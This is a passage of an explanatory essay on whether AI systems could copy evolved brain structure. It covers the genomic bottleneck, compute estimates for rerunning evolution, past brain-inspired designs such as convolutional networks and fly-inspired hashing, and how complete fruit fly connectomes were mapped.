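# Copying evolved brain structure for AI from brain maps, cell atlases and developmental biology

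## What would it mean to copy evolution's work instead of repeating it?

One proposal for building AI systems is to copy the evolved structure of real brains into artificial neural networks before they see any data. These networks usually begin training from random settings, whereas animals begin life with brains that natural selection has already organised. Researchers would work out that organisation from maps of the connections in pieces of brain tissue, catalogues of brain cells, studies of how genes direct a brain's growth, and recordings of brain activity. If evolved structure matters and nobody copies it, engineers will have to find something equally good by search, and evolution's search took some 600 million years.

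Neurons are the cells that carry signals through a brain. A neuron receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along another branching fibre, the axon. The signal crosses from the axon to the next cell at a small, specialised contact called a synapse. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a piece of tissue and the synapses that join them. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and its first connectome took a decade of manual work, according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026). For the human brain, *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) uses round figures of $10^{11}$ neurons and at least a thousand synapses for each, which gives at least $10^{14}$ connections.

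Neurons also come in cell types, which are classes of neurons that share gene expression (the set of genes a cell has switched on), shape, connections or function. Jain and Lichtman think the fruit fly may have more than a thousand types, each with its own shape, gene expression and rules about which cells to connect to.

In machine learning, a prior, or inductive bias, is structure that a learner has before it sees data and that makes some solutions easier to learn than others. Zador illustrates this with the series 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people continue with 10. A learner that may use any polynomial of degree four has five adjustable numbers and only four data points, so it can fit the series perfectly and still predict 42. A learner that allows only straight lines has to answer 10. But the straight-line learner would fail on a series that curves. By the "no free lunch" theorem, no learner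 does well on every possible problem, so a good prior is one that suits the problems the learner will actually face.

### Two loops

Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, thinks that animals owe most of their competence to priors of this kind. He notes that one system for answering questions about images trained on more than $10^7$ labelled examples, and a child would have to ask a question every second for months to collect as many. Children clearly don't learn that way, but they do receive a great many unlabelled sights and sounds. AI researchers including Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have suspected that the brain has a powerful unsupervised algorithm for learning from them.

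Zador replies by pointing to other animals. A colt walks within hours, and spiders hunt from the start. Many animals function well after $10^5$ seconds of life, a little over a day, and it is hard to see how any learning algorithm could manage that from scratch. He also cites an experiment on closely related species of deer mouse, which dig burrows of very different length and complexity. Pups raised by mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. In Stallard's 2019 press release for the laboratory, Zador contrasts squirrels, which jump between trees within weeks of birth, with mice, which never learn to.

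Evolution and learning are two nested optimisation processes. Evolution is the outer loop, in which genomes vary across generations and the feedback is the number of offspring. Learning is the inner loop, in which experience changes one animal's synapses during its lifetime. Learning can adjust a synapse directly, but natural selection affects synapses only through the genome, which influences wiring as the brain grows.

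Evolution, the outer loop, leaves some things to learning because the world changes. Zador imagines two species that end up equally capable, one born at 98% of its mature performance and the other at 50%, with a month of learning ahead of it. In a stable world, the first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. However, a fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees but not the location of this year's groves. Selection therefore favours a mixture of innate ability and learning, and part of what an animal inherits is a readiness to learn particular things fast. On this account, the outer loop also produces the brain's ability to learn efficiently.

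Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, but language models have since closed much of that gap. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, attributes the improvement since 2020 to vast amounts of computing power, with better algorithms multiplying its effect. Those abilities evidently don't require evolved structure. Zador's narrower claim, that evolved structure lets animals learn from far less data, still stands.

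### What the search would cost

The best-known estimate of how much computation it would take to run the outer loop again comes from Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a draft report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. "TAI" is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The report estimates how much computation training such a system might need, and one of its reference points is all the computation that nervous systems performed on the way to modern humans. It measures computation in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation in a computer.

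The sum has three inputs. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor over that time was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, at $10^4$ FLOP per second, and that about $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any moment. This gives

$$10^{16}\ \text{s} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4}\ \text{FLOP/s} = 10^{41}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

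Treating every ancestor as a worm is a more reasonable approximation than it sounds. Seven billion people at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each total $7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP per second, slightly less than the worms' $10^{25}$, and for most of the past there were hardly any people.

Google's language model PaLM took about $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train, according to a 2022 summary of Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. That is nearly seventeen orders of magnitude less than $10^{41}$. Epoch later found that the computation used in the largest training runs grows about 3.6-fold a year, according to Astral Codex Ten. At that pace, it would take about thirty years to get from PaLM to $10^{41}$ FLOP, and the pace may not last.

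Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that the figure counts only neurons. Neurons fire in response to a world, so anyone rerunning evolution has to simulate the world too. That could take anywhere from as much computation as the video game Minecraft to far more than a supercomputer uses to model the Earth's atmosphere. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a forum post, likewise argues that the bound may be vastly too low. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Sempere's post thought that a very long run of fairly simple games might be enough.

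In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed to simulate the environment, but they couldn't make headway and turned to energy instead. Their draft takes the total energy that the Earth has received from the Sun and converts it into computation at the efficiency of a human brain, which gives $6 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP, or of a whole human body, which gives $2 \times 10^{40}$. They regard both as upper limits, since most organisms presumably compute less per unit of energy than people do. If they are right, Cotra's estimate is too high by a factor of two to five, a small difference on this scale.

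Cotra gave the evolution figure only 10% of the weight in her forecast, and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note accompanying the draft, that her estimates were "very much in flux". Her forecast put transformative AI around 2050, which now looks late. Astral Codex Ten attributes the error mainly to algorithmic progress, which Cotra assumed would run at about 30% a year but turned out nearer 200%. The error is little evidence about whether the $10^{41}$ figure is right, since dropping the extreme reference points barely changes her result.

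A more serious reservation is that the number estimates the computation evolution used, and a designed search need not be so wasteful. Most of the animals in the sum left no descendants near the human line. Cotra's own "genome anchor" estimates the computation for a more efficient search. It assumes that evolution searched among small genomes that code for large brains, a far smaller space than that of all possible large brains, and that engineers could search this space with gradients, the calculated directions of improvement used to train neural networks. That lowers the estimate to about $10^{33}$ FLOP. But *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) points out that each candidate genome has to unfold into a whole brain before anyone can test it.

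Some researchers would rather repeat the search than copy its result. In *Why AI Needs a Genome* (2021), a Nautilus article that Zador's laboratory paid for, Blake Richards of McGill University said that engineers should optimise a system, start the next generation from the optimum, and repeat, rather than hardwire particular behaviours. This keeps evolution's outer loop of successive generations but replaces blind variation with faster optimisation.

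The other end of Cotra's range is a single childhood. A brain at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second running for the $10^9$ seconds it takes to grow up performs $10^{24}$ FLOP, less than PaLM's training run. Cotra doubted that engineers could match a child's efficiency and moved her median for this case up to $10^{28}$. Without that adjustment, a childhood takes seventeen orders of magnitude less computation than the evolutionary history that prepared the brain for it. An engineer who could start where a newborn starts would not have to repeat most of that computation. Whatever natural selection passed on to the newborn had to fit inside a single fertilised egg.

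### Why the genome cannot be a wiring list

DNA is a string of four kinds of chemical letter, so each position carries at most two bits. The human genome has about $3 \times 10^9$ positions, which makes

$$3 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 0.75\ \text{gigabytes}.$$

Compare a plain list of the brain's connections. To name one neuron out of $10^{11}$ takes $\log_2 10^{11} \approx 37$ bits, and the list has to name a target for each of $10^{14}$ synapses:

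$$10^{14} \times 37\ \text{bits} = 3.7 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bits} \approx 460\ \text{terabytes}.$$

The list is about 600,000 times too long to fit in the genome, a gap Zador calls six orders of magnitude. For the cortex alone, the brain's folded outer sheet, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that the list needs at least $10^{15}$ bits, five to six orders of magnitude more than the genome can hold.

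A more compact list of connections still wouldn't fit in the genome. The order in which a neuron's thousand partners appear is irrelevant, and leaving it out reduces the list to about 28 bits per synapse. If each neuron could also connect only to its nearest 100,000 neighbours, a synapse would take about 8 bits, but the total would still be $8 \times 10^{14}$ bits, more than 100,000 times what the genome can hold. That total leaves out the strengths of the synapses, and the genome also has to specify the rest of the body.

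In small animals, by contrast, the genome can have room to specify every neural connection. The worm's 302 neurons allow $302^2$, or about 90,000, possible connections. Recording whether each is present or absent takes one bit, and the worm's genome can carry about $2 \times 10^8$ bits, roughly two thousand times what the complete list requires. Worms of one inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

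Zador named the mismatch in large brains the "genomic bottleneck". He concludes that a mammal's genome must hold rules for wiring, because it is too small to hold the wiring itself. Rules can be very short. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size. Slightly more complex rules can let an axon recognise its target by molecules on the target's surface, or repeat the same small circuit thousands of times across the cortex. Zador suspects that the limit is also useful, because only fairly general rules fit within it, and general rules should transfer to new situations. Shuvaev and colleagues later used that idea to build an algorithm for compressing artificial networks. Zador also notes that one lungfish has a genome more than forty times the size of ours. He takes this as a hint that the limit is no accident, since a bigger genome was possible, but the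 example is equally consistent with most of the lungfish's extra DNA having nothing to do with wiring.

Rules can generate enormous networks, but they cannot create information. If a brain grew by following its rules exactly, with no accidents and no input from outside, the shortest full description of its adult wiring would be no longer than a description of the genome and the machinery that reads it. Any further information in the wiring has to come from chance events during growth or from the environment. The figure of $10^{15}$ bits doesn't measure how much further information there is, because it is the length of a list of the wiring, and a perfectly regular grid of neurons would have a list just as long.

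Some of the excess is presumably noise that makes no difference to the animal. The rest comes through the senses, because the genome can omit whatever the environment reliably supplies. Zador's example is the rat's sense of place. The hippocampus, a region deep in the brain, contains cells that each become active when the rat is in a particular spot. These cells already work the first time young pups explore open ground outside the nest, so the ability to make a map is inborn. The map itself depends on the ground the pups walk on, and they form a new one in each new place.

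### What there is to copy

The most literal option is to copy the finished adult wiring. A connectome gives an engineer a graph, with neurons as points and synapses as links. The engineer can build a simulated network with exactly those links and fit everything else by training. The result is called a connectome-constrained model. Building it doesn't require knowing how the brain grew or why it is wired as it is. But the map describes one individual and omits important properties. Jain and Lichtman stress that receptors, ion channels and the chemicals that alter how whole circuits behave are largely invisible in purely anatomical reconstructions, so the engineer has to infer them or guess.

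Evolution handed down the program for growing a brain, not the finished network. With a working version of that program, an engineer could generate any number of networks, perhaps at sizes that no animal has. None of them would carry an animal's memories, so the program would be the closest thing to a pure prior. It is also the hardest to get at, because the rules in DNA take effect through proteins and moving cells, and finding out what network a genome produces requires modeling the growth. Jain and Lichtman suggest training AI models on finished connectomes until they can generate artificial ones that pass for real, which would avoid modeling growth. Such a model would have captured regularities in the result of growth, which may or may not be the rules that the genome uses.

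A catalogue of cell types shows how many kinds of unit a brain uses, where they sit and which genes distinguish them. A region with unusually many types is a plausible place to look for detailed inborn instructions. Cell types also make it possible to write wiring rules compactly. With a thousand types, the figure for the fly, a table of every ordered pair, giving the chance that a neuron of the first type connects to a neuron of the second, has a million entries. At one byte per entry, the table takes up one megabyte, which would fit in a genome many times over. A catalogue based on gene activity alone isn't enough to fill in the table, because that also requires data on the wiring.

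Recordings of brain activity show, for example, how thousands of neurons respond while an animal watches a film. An engineer can train an artificial network to reproduce these responses without knowing anything about the genes or synapses, and hope that the network picks up some of the brain's way of handling images. This is the most practical option because it needs only ordinary training. It is also the furthest from what the animal inherited, since the responses depend on its life so far and the film as well as its genes.

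### Inherited and learned structure in one brain

The central difficulty in copying evolution's work is that adult wiring and adult activity both mix what the animal inherited with what it learned. Evolution and experience shape the same synapses, and nothing in an electron microscope image marks a synapse as inherited or learned. Human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing any face prefer faces on first exposure, so some of the circuitry for faces must be inborn. But adults learn to recognise particular faces, so a map of an adult's face area would contain both inborn and learned structure.

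Shuvaev and colleagues go further and say that there is no crisp distinction between inborn and learned abilities, because learning builds on the inborn ones. That seems right, so we shouldn't expect to be able to sort an adult's synapses into inherited and learned. But structure that recurs in every member of a species, or that is present before the animal has had any experience, is a good candidate for the inherited part. Jain and Lichtman recommend comparing connectomes across species, stages of development and kinds of learning.

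How much of a problem the mixture is depends on what the copy is for. Whole-brain emulation aims to simulate one particular brain closely enough that the simulation behaves as that individual would. Because the learned synapses hold the individual's memories, an emulation needs the whole $10^{15}$-bit list, along with synaptic strengths and the physiology of the cells. Someone who wants a prior needs only what members of the species have in common at the start, which for a human is at most the genome's 0.75 gigabytes plus whatever can be taken for granted about growth and surroundings. An emulation fails if it gets the individual wrong, whereas a copied prior succeeds if a network that has it learns new tasks from less data than a network without it, even if the prior is wrong about a great many synapses. Even a perfect emulation of a mouse would not show an engineer which parts of it to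 reuse in a machine without a mouse's body.

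## Has copying brain anatomy into machine learning worked before?

Engineers have copied features of nervous systems into artificial networks several times. One result, the convolutional network, became the standard tool of computer vision, and its design goes back to experiments on cats.

In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) shone patterns of light onto a screen in front of forty anaesthetised cats and used fine electrodes to record from 303 cells in the visual cortex, the part of the cortex that handles signals from the eyes. They classed 233 as "simple" cells, which fire most strongly to a bar or edge of light at one angle and position. Turning the bar by five or ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 were "complex" cells, which also prefer one angle but respond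 to the bar anywhere within a wider region.

To explain this, Hubel and Wiesel proposed that each complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that prefer the same angle but at staggered positions. An edge at that angle anywhere in the region would excite at least one simple cell, which would then excite the complex cell. They called the scheme tentative and warned against taking it literally. They had inferred the connections from the cells' responses rather than tracing them, so the anatomy that engineers later copied was an informed guess.

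### From the cat to the convolutional network

Fukushima (1980) turned the guess into a working program in *Neocognitron*. He was at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, where he worked closely with neurophysiologists, according to the Franklin Institute's *Kunihiko Fukushima*. His network alternates layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. An S-cell receives input from a small patch of the layer below and responds to one feature there. A C-cell receives input from a group of S-cells that respond to the same feature at neighbouring positions, and fires if any of them does. When the network recognises a letter A, the first S-layer picks out its pointed top and the joints where the crossbar meets the sides. An S-cell in the next S-layer fires only if these parts lie in roughly the right arrangement. In the last layer, one C-cell covers the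 whole image and fires for an A wherever it appears.

The patch that feeds a cell is its local receptive field. Fukushima added a second constraint, now known as weight sharing. A weight is the strength of an artificial connection. If the inputs are $x_j$ and the output of the cell at position $i$ is $z_i$, then in one dimension

$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j \ \ \text{(separate weights)}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j w_{i-j}\,x_j \ \ \text{(shared weights)}.$$

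In the second formula the weight depends only on how far the input is from the cell, so every cell applies the same pattern of weights at its own location. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution.

Small receptive fields and weight sharing greatly reduce the number of weights. Fukushima's input was a 16-by-16 grid of light detectors, 256 in all, and each sheet of cells in the first S-layer also had 256 cells. If every cell received every input, a sheet would need $256 \times 256 = 65{,}536$ weights. With a 5-by-5 receptive field for each cell, it needs about $256 \times 25 = 6{,}400$. If the cells also share weights, it needs only 25. Sharing also makes a feature learned in one part of the image available in every other part.

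Fukushima knew that he was going beyond the biology. When one cell in a sheet responded strongly, his program strengthened its connections and made the same change to every other cell in the sheet. He wrote that nobody knew whether real synapses do this. He also knew of experiments that contradicted Hubel and Wiesel's scheme, such as complex cells that receive input directly from the relay station below the cortex, but he kept it as a description of the main flow of signals.

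He trained the network by showing it the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, without labels. It then recognised them when he shifted them, distorted them or added noise. It could learn all ten digits only if he carefully tuned the settings and the way he presented the digits. He thought this was because the network had too few sheets of cells, and his computer had too little memory to add more. He did not compare the network with other methods.

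The comparisons came after the learning rule changed. The network in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* kept local receptive fields and shared weights but learned by backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it. On digits from US postal codes, its error rate was about 1% when it could decline to classify about 9% of them. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) described a convolutional cheque reader that had record accuracy and was processing several million cheques a day. In 2012 a much larger convolutional network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. The right answer was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

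It is debatable how much of the convolutional network's design came from research on the cat's visual system. In *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series*, LeCun and Bengio describe the design as a combination of local receptive fields, shared weights and subsampling, which lowers the resolution from layer to layer. They trace local receptive fields to the Perceptron, a learning machine of the early 1960s, and say it appeared at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery in the cat. Engineers might have thought of local receptive fields without any neuroscience. The alternation between detecting features and adding tolerance for shifts more clearly came from biology.

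### What weight sharing adds

Real neurons cannot share weights exactly, because each synapse changes according to what happens at that synapse. *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures* (2018) calls exact sharing "a requirement with no empirical support", but describes local receptive fields as very realistic. Cells that prefer a given angle appear throughout the visual cortex, but according to the review *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), no explicit weight sharing produces them.

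In *Towards Biologically Plausible Convolutional Networks*, Pogodin, Lillicrap and colleagues (2021) measured how much accuracy convolutional networks gain from sharing weights, which neurons cannot do. They trained two versions of the same network on ImageNet, one with shared weights and one with the same local receptive fields but separate weights for every cell. The version with shared weights classified 63.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 46.7% for the other.

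They also tried two ways a brain might recover the loss. The first was to show smaller networks each image in many shifted positions, so that different cells would learn the same thing. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small pictures, sixteen copies of each image narrowed the gap from 7.4 and 9.4 percentage points to 3.3 on both. The second was a phase resembling sleep, in which connections within a layer bring groups of cells to the same activity, so that the cells above them all receive the same input. A simple learning rule then pulls the weights of those cells towards their average. With such a phase after every batch of 256 images, the ImageNet score rose to 61.7%. That is too frequent to resemble real sleep, and with a phase every hundred batches the score was only 54.5%. In the large experiments the team also skipped the simulated sleep and set the weights directly to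 their averages, after showing separately that the process would converge. So the brain could have something close to weight sharing, but there is no direct evidence that it does.

The closest biological counterpart to weight sharing may be in development. A genome that uses one set of rules to build the same small circuit all over the cortex needs less information, much as a convolutional network needs fewer parameters because it reuses its weights. But the brain's copies then learn separately, each from its own inputs, whereas a convolutional network keeps its copies identical throughout training.

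### How a fly tags a smell

The fruit fly's sense of smell supplied a different kind of idea, one for similarity search. When a fly learns that an odour comes with sugar or an electric shock, it has to recognise that odour later and respond the same way to very similar ones. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017) noted in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* that search engines face a similar task. To find images like a given one among billions, a computer can give each image a short tag, or hash, and compare the tags. Locality-sensitive hashing makes similar items likely to get similar tags.

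The fly computes its tag in three steps. First, its 50 types of smell receptor encode an odour as 50 firing rates and pass these to 50 types of relay neuron, where inhibition evens out the overall level so that strong and weak smells of the same substance produce similar signals. The relay neurons then connect to about 2,000 Kenyon cells in the mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six relay neurons, apparently picked at random. Finally, a single large inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5% of Kenyon cells, and the hundred or so still firing are the tag.

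A toy version has five inputs and ten cells, and each cell adds up a different pair of inputs. In a fly the connections would be random, but using every pair once makes the sums easy to check. The three most active cells form the tag. Odours A and B are similar, C is different, and each odour's inputs add up to 20.

| Odour (five inputs) | 1+2 | 1+3 | 1+4 | 1+5 | 2+3 | 2+4 | 2+5 | 3+4 | 3+5 | 4+5 | Tag |
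|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (9, 1, 5, 2, 3) | 10 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1+3, 1+5, 1+4 |
| B (8, 2, 6, 1, 3) | 10 | 14 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 | 1+3, 1+5, 1+2 |
| C (1, 8, 3, 6, 2) | 9 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 11 | 14 | 10 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 2+4, 2+3, 2+5 |

A and B share two of their three cells, and C shares none with either. A fly that had learned to avoid A would therefore partly avoid B and ignore C.

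Conventional locality-sensitive hashing instead makes the output shorter than the input. It multiplies every input by a random number, adds up the results, and repeats this a few times. With five inputs, each sum takes ten operations (five multiplications and five additions), whereas a fly-style cell that adds two inputs takes two. Thirty operations are therefore enough for three conventional sums or fifteen fly-style cells.

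Dasgupta and colleagues gave both methods the same number of operations and tested them on collections of 10,000 images or words. For 1,000 queries, they measured how well the nearest neighbours according to the tags matched the true ones. Replacing dense random numbers with the fly's sparse connections did not reduce accuracy and cut that part of the computation by a factor of 20. The gain in accuracy came from expanding the number of cells and then keeping the most active ones. On one image collection, with tags of length four, this scored 32.4%. Keeping a fixed random set of cells instead, which amounts to the conventional method, scored 17.7%. With a larger expansion, closer to the fly's, the score on handwritten digits was 44.8%, against 16.0% for conventional hashing.

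Those were the most favourable cases, since the advantage was largest for very short tags. The rival method was also a plain version. Engineers have since added refinements to it, such as multiple tables and tags learned from the data, and Dasgupta and colleagues accepted that the fly's method would need them too for practical use. Still, the comparison tested each of the fly's tricks separately and showed which one helped.

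The algorithm copies the fly's expansion, the number of inputs to each cell and the fraction of cells to keep. It draws its connections at random instead of copying the fly's, which number about 12,000 (2,000 Kenyon cells with six inputs each). If the fly's wiring here really is random, a complete map of it in one fly would add little for this purpose beyond confirming the three numbers the algorithm already uses.

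### Copies with more biological detail

VOneNet copies the brain more literally. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020), in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, replaced the first stage of existing convolutional networks with a model of primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process images. Its filters respond to stripes of a given angle and width, in proportions taken from recordings of real neurons. The model also has simple and complex cells and adds random noise like that of real neurons. Training adjusted only the layers after it.

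The team tested these networks on images with ordinary corruptions, such as blur, and on adversarial images, which an attacker has altered slightly to make a network fail. On the combined test, the new networks beat the originals by 18 percentage points and the best existing defences by 3, but they were a few points less accurate on ordinary images. When the team took out one component at a time, removing the noise hurt performance on adversarial images the most. A good part of the benefit therefore came from imitating how unreliable neurons are, which is easy to do by adding noise and doesn't require a wiring map.

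In *Neural Circuit Policies Enabling Auditable Autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) trained a network with 19 neurons and 253 synapses to keep a car in its lane. Its four layers of sensory, inter-, command and motor neurons are copied from circuits in the worm *C. elegans*. The connections are sparse, and the command neurons feed back to one another. The equations for each neuron, also based on the worm, let its speed of response vary with its input. The team reported that the network generalised better and was more robust to noise than networks orders of magnitude larger.

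The count of 19 neurons is a little misleading, because an ordinary convolutional network first reduced the camera image to 32 numbers. The layers came from the worm, but the program placed the individual connections at random within the rules, and training set their strengths. Lane-keeping is also a narrow task, so the result is good evidence that sparse, layered controllers can be compact and robust, but weaker evidence that the worm's particular layout is the reason.

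### When less structure won

The vision transformer is the main case on the other side. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) cut each image into small square patches and fed them to a transformer, the type of network behind language models. Any patch can draw information from any other from the first layer on, so the network lacks most of the locality built into convolutional networks and has to learn that neighbouring patches belong together.

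With the standard ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million training images, large vision transformers scored below comparable convolutional networks. After training on Google's private collection of about 300 million images, the largest transformer reached 88.55% on ImageNet against 87.54% for a leading convolutional network, and it took less computation to train. A prior should help most when data are scarce, and less as the data come to supply the same information.

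The vision transformer kept some built-in structure. As Pogodin and colleagues point out, it applies the same weights to every patch, so it still has weight sharing, the least biologically plausible feature. Engineers found they could drop locality, which is more like the brain.

Later work showed that much of transformers' early lead over convolutional networks came from training budgets and methods. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) updated a convolutional network with training methods and design choices from transformers, and the result matched or beat a leading vision transformer. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and reached about the same accuracy as transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. The largest vision models still moved to transformers. DINOv3, which Meta released in 2025, is a transformer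 with seven billion parameters trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Meta also trained small convolutional networks to imitate it, for use where computing power is limited. At large scale, built-in locality does little harm but no longer gives an obvious advantage.

### The bitter lesson and a reply

Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had generalised from such cases in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped for a while, but that search and learning, general methods that improve with more computation, eventually overtook this approach. He advised building in only the methods that can discover structure, not the structure itself. He acknowledged that modern vision systems use convolution and certain invariances,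 so by his own account a little built-in structure had survived.

Sutton's argument was aimed at knowledge that people think up. Evolved wiring is the result of an enormous search, and search is one of the general methods he favours, so reusing that wiring is different from hand-coding a theory of vision. But his argument still partly applies to the cases here, because in each of them a person looked at a nervous system, decided what mattered and wrote that into a program. The bet against built-in structure also depends only on data and computation continuing to grow, whatever the structure's origin.

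Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023) make the neuroscientists' case in *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*. They point out that pioneers of aviation did study birds, contrary to the common remark that engineers don't study birds to build better planes. They add that aeronautical engineers aren't trying to match a bird, whereas AI researchers do want to match human intelligence. They propose an "embodied Turing test", in which an artificial animal has to behave in its surroundings as the living one does. They think AI lags most in skilled movement and coping with unexpected situations, the abilities that have been evolving longest.

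Physical tasks are a sensible place to look for useful priors, since experience in a physical body is slow and expensive to collect, unlike text and images. But Zador and colleagues proposed their test as a goal, and they had no copied circuit that came close to passing it. The strongest historical example in their favor is still the convolutional network, which succeeded in a field where data later became plentiful.

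### What the successful transfers had in common

Each of these systems relied mainly on a short principle. Fukushima needed the idea of pooling the same feature over neighbouring positions, and the hashing algorithm needed an expansion and a cut-off. VOneNet copied the most biological detail, but that detail was mainly a statistical description of the cells in one brain area and did not include which cell connects to which.

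*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) applies the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of description to proposals for learning from brains. The computational level is the problem the brain is solving, the algorithmic level is the procedure and representations it uses, and the implementation level is the physical mechanism. Most of the successes above are at the algorithmic level. Mineault and colleagues think detailed simulation at the implementation level is many years away and computationally very inefficient. They also warn that it is hard to tell in advance which properties of the brain are critical, so focusing only on the computational and algorithmic levels could miss them.

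All of these transfers depended on someone understanding a circuit well enough to state its principle, and the best-understood circuits, at the edges of the nervous system, were copied first. Nobody has such a principle for most of the brain, and a complete map is attractive partly because it might let engineers copy a circuit before they understand it. An early attempt with the fly's visual system gave discouraging results. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) found that the real wiring's apparent advantage largely disappeared under fair controls.

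## What have complete fruit fly brain maps shown about inborn computation?

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the most complex animal whose complete brain wiring researchers have mapped. It is useful for studying inherited structure because it does not need to be taught many of its skills. A male fly courts by chasing a female and vibrating his wings to make a song specific to his species. Experience can modify this behaviour, but two genes, *fruitless* and *doublesex*, largely determine whether a fly grows the neurons for it. A brain map should show the circuits involved, and comparing several maps should show which parts of the wiring recur from fly to fly.

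### How researchers map a fly's nervous system

The largest map so far covers the brain and nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord) of one male. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*. They dissected the tissue from a five-day-old fly and imaged it with seven electron microscopes for 13 months. Each microscope used a beam of ions to shave a very thin layer off the tissue, photographed the fresh surface with electrons, and repeated the process. The stacked images contain 160 trillion points, spaced 8 nanometres apart in every direction, and cover 0.082 cubic millimetres of tissue.

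An artificial neural network then traces the neurons through the stack. It starts at one point inside a cell and works outwards until it has found the rest of the cell (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The network can fuse two neighbours or break one neuron into pieces, so people have to proofread the results. This took about 44 person-years for the male fly, or roughly half an hour per neuron. Other networks find the synapses and predict from their appearance which chemical, or neurotransmitter, each neuron releases. The neurotransmitter largely determines whether the neuron excites or inhibits its partners.

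News reports disagree about how many connections the male map contains. Januszewski and Jain give 125 million, while The New Indian Express gives more than 300 million. Both figures come from the same data. In a fly, one site that releases neurotransmitter usually faces several receiving sites. The software detected 46 million release sites and 312 million receiving sites, which is where the larger figure comes from. But only 40.1% of these contacts have a proofread neuron on both sides, and

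$$0.401 \times 312\ \text{million} \approx 125\ \text{million}.$$

The other contacts have at least one side on a fragment that nobody has attached to a neuron. Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, counted 124,177,617 contacts between identified neurons in the public data. So a "complete" map contains practically every neuron but fewer than half of the contacts. About 18% of the sites the software marks as contacts are false, and it misses about 19% of the real ones.

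The main fly maps are:

| Map | Published | Coverage | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hemibrain | 2020 | About half of a female's central brain | About 25,000 |
| Larva | 2023 | Whole brain of an immature fly | 3,016 |
| FlyWire | 2024 | Whole brain of an adult female | 139,255 |
| Brain and nerve cord (BANC) | June 2026 | Brain and cord of another adult female | 155,916 at least roughly proofread |
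| Male central nervous system | September 2026 | Brain and cord of an adult male | 166,700 |

FlyWire has about 50 million synapses between identified neurons. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, FlyWire's main additions to the hemibrain map were the visual regions, a lower region that the hemibrain mostly missed, and coverage of both sides of the brain. These additions let researchers trace pathways from the senses to the outputs.

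*Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* describes BANC, the female map. The paper appeared in *Nature* on 8 June 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*. Like the male map, BANC links the brain to the cord through an intact neck, but it is less finished. Only 18% of its synapses have identified neurons on both sides, and it lacks the outermost layer of the visual system. Some news reports call the male map the second complete fly connectome and leave out FlyWire, which covers the brain but not the cord.

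### How alike two flies are

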